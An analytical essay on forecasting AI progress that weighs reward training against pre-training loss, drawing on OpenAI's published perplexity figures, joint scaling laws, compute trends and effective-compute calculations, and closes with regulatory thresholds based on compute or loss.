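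Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reward training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reward training can make them more reliable. If it has each of the necessary skills but can't combine them, reward training may teach it to, if it occasionally succeeds by chance. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first. As evidence for the second case, Qu cites an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but never the combination f(g(x)). Reward training then taught it to combine them.

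Qu tested this view with artificial tasks and three small language models. Some models could carry out each skill reliably but did not improve with reward training, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills, reward training brought large gains.

This happens because errors compound across steps, as they do in exact-match scores. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.5, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a success, and the other groups provide no learning signal. If worked examples raise the probability for each step to 0.8, 84 percent of groups contain a success, so a small improvement before reward training can determine whether it works at all.

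Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reward training directly to models partway through pre-training, and that the models then succeeded more often, whether given one attempt or many. When they first trained the models on worked solutions, as developers usually do, reward training mainly made the models' answers less varied. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from the usual sequence of training stages rather than from the rewards themselves.

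### Laws that join the two stages

If the results of reward training depend on the base model, a forecaster needs a law that covers both stages. Shen and colleagues fitted one to their chess models, which had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. They combined different amounts of pre-training and reward training in 36 ways and got

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

Here R is the success rate on one attempt, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens, and C_RL is the compute used for reward training. The function f gives the success rate after 10²⁰ operations of reward training, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. Both functions are fits to the data.

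Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after reward training, and the loss predicted these scores better than it predicted the scores before reward training. At the highest level of reward-training compute, the ranking of models by loss matched their ranking by success rate almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Models trained on more text also improved faster with additional reward training, and the number of tokens mattered more than the number of parameters.

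Shen and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in language. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on mathematical text and saved 14 copies at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Copies with lower loss again reached higher scores after reward training, and those trained on more text improved faster. This test used one model size and one pre-training run, so it can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more text.

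Combining this law with a Chinchilla-style equation lets a developer estimate how to divide a compute budget between pre-training and reward training. In the chess experiments, the best share for reward training rose with the total budget, from about 20 percent at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28 percent where a 680-million-parameter model was best. These shares maximize success on a single attempt, but more pre-training was often better for success within 16 attempts.

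*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also finds that the best method depends on the compute budget and the measure. It compares the usual separate training stages with a unified procedure, counting all compute from pre-training onwards. At the largest budgets, the unified procedure gave higher accuracy, while separate stages generally solved more problems when models had many attempts. On tests of generalization, the unified procedure did better on both measures at almost every budget.

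Premise 2 of the forecasting argument holds for rewards because the Chinchilla equation alone gives neither f nor g. But pre-training loss still helps predict how well a model will perform after reward training, and a developer can measure the missing relation by applying the same reward training to several smaller models. Shen's law covers only one source of pre-training text and one set of reward problems. A developer who changes either would have to check whether the fitted relation still holds.

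## Did recent models improve through lower prediction loss or through new signals?

Premise 3 of the forecasting argument is that the largest recent gains in ability came from changes to the training text or the training objective. Until November 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence about this, because AI companies rarely publish the losses of their base models. That month OpenAI released loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, in Jakub Pachocki's essay on perplexity. The figures suggest that most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025 did not come from better prediction. Loss has fallen quickly since early 2026, and the premise is harder to judge for that period.

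### OpenAI's loss figures

All the models predicted the same text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code with OpenAI's permission. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct tokens.

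| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

OpenAI's chart also shows that GPT-5.2 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-5.5 is a year newer. Microsoft puts its own model in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol.

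Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight segments to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Within the first period, loss dropped quickly at the start and then, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly changed until 2026. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year.

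Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in December 2026, and it also falls over time. Companies use different test texts, so readers can compare only models on the same curve.

### The case for prediction

Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's general ability and that later training draws it out. In the OpenAI essay, he lists the abilities that came with successive models: GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 learned tasks from examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations, and GPT-4 reasoned productively in steps. Below a loss of 0.8, OpenAI's models became much stronger at cybersecurity and mathematics.

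Mathematics is his best example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce important results. The results therefore can't be explained by researchers only then starting to test for the ability.

The example still doesn't isolate the effect of loss. OpenAI does not describe the later training that this model received, and a newer model may well have had more reward training on mathematics than its predecessors. To separate the effect of loss from that of later training, OpenAI would have to give the same later training to base models with losses of, say, 0.85 and 0.76, and test them on the same problems. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

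Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low loss doesn't show that a model's answers are correct, according to the news site PYMNTS. For example, if a test text contains a common programming mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's chart much as Pachocki does, and is struck by how well loss still tracks people's impressions of the models. He says pre-training gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and tasks) lets the model apply it. On this view, progress can come from any of the three, but later training and the harness can add little if the base model is weak.

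### More ability at the same loss

GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, especially at mathematics and programming, even though its loss on this test is only slightly lower. GPT-5.5 is also much stronger than GPT-4.5, despite their similar losses. Something other than loss on this test has to account for the difference in both pairs, and the main candidates are reward training and the longer reasoning it makes possible.

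Pachocki concedes that the test can't measure chain-of-thought reasoning, because it scores the base model's immediate prediction of each next token, without letting the model write out its reasoning first.

His claim that later training only draws out existing ability is compatible with these facts, because there is more than one way to divide the credit for an improvement that two changes produce together. Suppose a company has an old and a new base model, and an old and a new method of later training. The table shows invented success rates on a mathematics test.

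| | Old later training | New later training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 10% | 40% |
| New base model | 15% | 80% |

Upgrading both the base model and the later training raises the score by 70 points. Upgrading the later training first adds 30 points, and upgrading the base model then adds 40. In the reverse order, the base model adds only 5 points and the later training adds 65. Neither order is a more correct way to divide the credit, which is why Pachocki can stress the base model while others stress reasoning.

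This ambiguity is smaller from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. If the base models are about equally good, the comparison stays in one row of the table, and most of the gain comes from later training and inference compute. The base models may still differ in ways that loss on OpenAI's code doesn't capture. A later base model could know more about biology, or it could have reached the same loss with fewer parameters. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so the developer can use more attempts during reward training and longer reasoning in deployment. In that case, better pre-training would have contributed to GPT-5.2 without appearing in the series.

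### Why the series is not a scaling law

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and only the test text was the same for every model. Raschka writes that he would still like to see loss plotted against training compute, but that plot could show a scaling law only if OpenAI had trained all the models in the same way on the same mix of text.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shortage of code in the training text adds 0.30 to a model's loss on code, and that this penalty scales as the number of code tokens to the power −0.366, the data exponent in the refitted Chinchilla law. If the developer doubles the share of code in the mix, the penalty falls to 0.23, so loss on the test falls by 0.07 without any increase in parameters, total tokens or compute. That drop is almost half of the drop from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76.

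Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains. OpenAI has not said how it changed the mix between models, so we can't tell from the series how much of the fall in loss would have happened with more compute and the same kind of text.

This also complicates premise 3. A fall in loss counts against the premise if it comes from extra compute, but supports it if it comes from a better text mix. Lower loss and new signals can therefore go together. Some of the improvement may also come from better architectures or optimizers, which move the curve away from the old scaling law without changing the text or the objective.

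### Possible artifacts

Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. One possible cause is the tokenizer, because OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage of code into 1,000 tokens, and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. This 5 percent drop in the number of tokens raises the reported loss by about 0.05, more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

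If OpenAI switched tokenizers without correcting the reported loss for the change, its later models would look worse than they are, and pre-training could have improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though the reported loss stayed flat. The switch would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Microsoft used OpenAI's tokenizer to test MAI-2 Base, so its figure is comparable with OpenAI's recent ones. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte. He also suggests new test texts that more companies can share.

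The test text is also small, which adds random error to each model's average loss. Suppose that the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and that the text is equivalent to 10,000 independent tokens. The text itself would have more tokens than that, because tokens in the same program are related. The standard error of a model's average loss is then 2/√10,000 = 0.02, which is about as large as a year's improvement before 2026 but far smaller than a year's improvement since. Much of this error would cancel when models are compared on the same text, because they all find the same passages difficult. Random noise is therefore a poor explanation for the change in slope.

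A more serious possibility is that recent models have seen text closely related to the test. OpenAI held the snapshot out of training, but related code could still enter the training data, for instance when programmers reuse the same functions elsewhere. Microsoft's model also did much better than GPT-4, which is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. But it isn't a fully independent check, because Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI and had access to the test text. Results on a new test, written after the models' training ended, would be more convincing.

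### The compute record

The flat stretch in loss coincided with a pause in the growth of OpenAI's training runs. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT generations each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

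GPT-4.5's poor reception is evidence that lower loss no longer guaranteed the best product, but it is not evidence that the scaling law had failed. By outside estimates, the model took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. Its loss on OpenAI's code matched that of a model from the following year, so larger scale did lower the loss. But many users found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

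You's estimates suggest that OpenAI went back to a smaller training run for GPT-5 partly because it had too few chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. The company also needed GPUs to serve its users and run experiments. Increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years requires ten times as much capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years would still require almost five times as much each year.

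Cost was also part of the reason OpenAI returned to smaller runs. Researchers had found that reward training and longer reasoning improved performance more cheaply than another very large pre-training run. That choice is therefore weak evidence of how well a larger run would have worked. Developments in 2026 suggested that pre-training had not reached its limit.

### When ability sped up

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat at the time. We would expect this pattern if new training signals caused the speedup.

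Epoch AI later analyzed four measures of ability and placed the acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and users spent more inference compute on each answer, all within a few months. We can't tell from the timing which of these changes mattered most, and they also depend on one another.

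One of the four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML V2 is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reward training has not focused on this kind of work. If so, WeirdML acts as a rough control group, because progress sped up only where developers had applied the new training. The comparison favours new signals over a general improvement in base models, but it sets only one benchmark against three broader measures, and the limit on attempts could also reduce the benefit of reasoning.

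The index shows no obvious speedup after OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast. It should have risen much faster if lower loss were the main driver of ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. However, the models with the lowest losses were too recent to affect that figure much, and equal steps on the index don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability.

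Premise 3 is therefore well supported for the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, at least for OpenAI. The evidence is that loss stayed flat, pre-training compute grew modestly, and ability began to improve faster when reasoning models arrived.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. It adds that AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute, or whether the research concerned data, architecture or something else.

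In *gw's Shortform*, a partial reconstruction by an outsider on the LessWrong forum, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that the fall is largely the result of a delay. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pre-training. Around March 2026, when METR's line bends, OpenAI finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its base models were using, so it could enlarge the next runs quickly. The model that solved the mathematics problems followed five or six months later, enough time for a large training run of three to four months.

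Averaging over a longer period makes this explanation plausible. Loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, or about 0.043 a year. That is twice METR's rate for the earlier period but less than a third of its rate for the later one. If OpenAI had released its improvements as they became available, loss might have fallen by the same total at a nearly steady rate. But the average doesn't rule out a real acceleration towards the end.

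The two explanations lead to different forecasts. At 0.156 a year, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69, which is in the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would take a little over five months. At 0.043 a year it would take about 20 months, and at 0.022, more than three years. If gw is right, progress will probably slow again once the backlog of delayed improvements runs out. Pachocki thinks AI-assisted research could bring many pre-training advances in quick succession as early as 2027, by analogy with the sudden progress in mathematics. The analogy is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes, because testing a pre-training idea requires experiments, whereas a mathematical proof mostly requires thought and checking.

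Premise 3 is therefore unresolved for 2026. If OpenAI mainly trained larger models on more of the same kind of text, the old scaling law could have predicted much of the fall in loss. If a better text mix caused most of the fall, the premise still holds. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the compute and the share of code for each point on its chart.

### Effective compute

Forecasters can avoid the problem of attribution by using effective compute, which counts better methods and data as if they were extra training compute. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold in a year. Over the same year, a better corpus halves the compute needed for a given loss, and better methods cut what remains by another third. These improvements are worth factors of 2 and 1.5, so

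growth in effective compute = 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12.

The forecaster can then apply a fitted scaling law as if the developer had used 12 times as much compute. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the reducible loss falls by 36 percent, compared with 22 percent from the fourfold increase in compute alone. Patel and Han's estimate that six years of better corpora had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute is a data factor of this kind, although they measured it with task scores.

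If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it grows 1,728-fold over three years. But suppose the developer runs out of easy improvements in data after the first year, while compute and methods keep improving at the same rate. Growth then slows to sixfold a year, and the three-year total is 12 × 6 × 6 = 432, a quarter of the forecast. A forecaster could not have predicted this slowdown from the first year's total. The trend is reliable only if each factor keeps growing at a steady rate, or if faster growth in one happens to offset slower growth in another.

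The size of a factor also depends on the test used to measure performance, so a figure for effective compute is meaningful only alongside that test. If a reasoning model scores as well on a mathematics test as an ordinary model trained with 30 times the compute, reward training counts as a factor of 30 on that test. It adds nothing on OpenAI's loss test, because OpenAI measures the base model before reward training. It might add very little on a test of factual recall.

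Even when loss is the agreed measure, converting a fall in loss into effective compute depends on the irreducible loss, which Pachocki says OpenAI does not know for its code. The next table uses three assumed values for the irreducible loss and the exponent of 0.178 to calculate how much more effective compute would produce the same fall in loss. The exponent comes from DeepMind's general text, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for OpenAI's models.

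| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute for a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute for a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 4.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.6 | 41 times | 25 times |

If the irreducible loss is 0.6, the fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 removes about half of the reducible loss, which drops from 0.31 to 0.16. If the irreducible loss is zero, the same fall removes only about a sixth. This is the arithmetic behind Pachocki's remark that smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the limit. Reaching his figure of 0.68 to 0.70 could be a modest step or a very large one, depending on the irreducible loss, which no one has measured.

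### Forecasting from loss and from ability

A loss law forecasts only how well a base model will predict a particular kind of text. A capability trend uses past scores alone to forecast scores at a future date, which is closer to what most people want to know, but it doesn't explain why scores have been rising.

If the Capabilities Index had kept rising at its earlier rate of about 8 points a year after April 2024, it would have gained about 13 points by December 2025. At the new rate of 15 points a year, it gained about 25, so a forecast based on the earlier rate would have been too low by almost half.

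By outside estimates, almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had been trained with only about twice as much total compute as GPT-4. Under a loss law with an exponent of 0.178, doubling compute lowers the reducible loss by 12 percent. A forecaster who used this law and knew OpenAI's future compute would have expected a small fall in loss, which agrees reasonably well with the nearly flat series. But the forecaster would not have predicted from the law that models would soon become much better at mathematics and programming.

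For the past few years, the trend in ability was therefore the more useful guide, despite its large error, because it captured some of the gains from new methods. But a forecaster can't tell from the trend when those methods will stop improving or when a new one will arrive. A forecaster who knows what a company plans to change can do better by using the loss law to estimate the next base model's loss, then training small models with the new rewards to see how loss relates to the final score, as in the chess experiments. This works best when the company's plans and training recipe stay close to those used for the small models.

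Capability trends also depend on which models one includes. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of a capability index for Anthropic's models, using only public models in one version and only the Opus family in another. One reading of the data is that the index jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. In its assessment, METR rejected the idea that there had been only a jump. If the original slope were 10 points a year, the index would rise 20 points in the two years after the jump at the old slope and about 33 at the new one. It is hard to tell the two slopes apart from a few data points just after the jump.

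Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores can overstate progress in ordinary work. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on his website, Ramez Naam argues that extrapolating this measure greatly overestimates what AI can do on real research tasks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon of OpenAI's models on the company's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

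That selection effect is real, and reward training probably strengthens it, because developers train on tasks of the same kind. But a few months of data are too few to establish a long-term slope. Staff may also give a better model harder or less clearly specified work, which would lower its success rate and hide some of its improvement. Naam's criticism is more persuasive as a warning against treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of real work than as a forecast.

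Governments have also assumed that training compute predicts ability. As Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶. Caputo warned that such rules would miss important models if companies got their gains from reasoning instead of larger pre-training runs. GPT-5 illustrates this problem, since it was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Caputo also suggested that pre-training might be nearing its limits, which has held up less well given how fast OpenAI's loss fell in 2026.

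Pachocki proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss has an advantage over compute as a basis for these limits because it reflects improvements in data and methods as well as in scale. Jared Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. If OpenAI had adopted a limit in 2023 based only on perplexity and set just below GPT-4's loss, GPT-4.5 would probably have crossed it, but GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, might not have.
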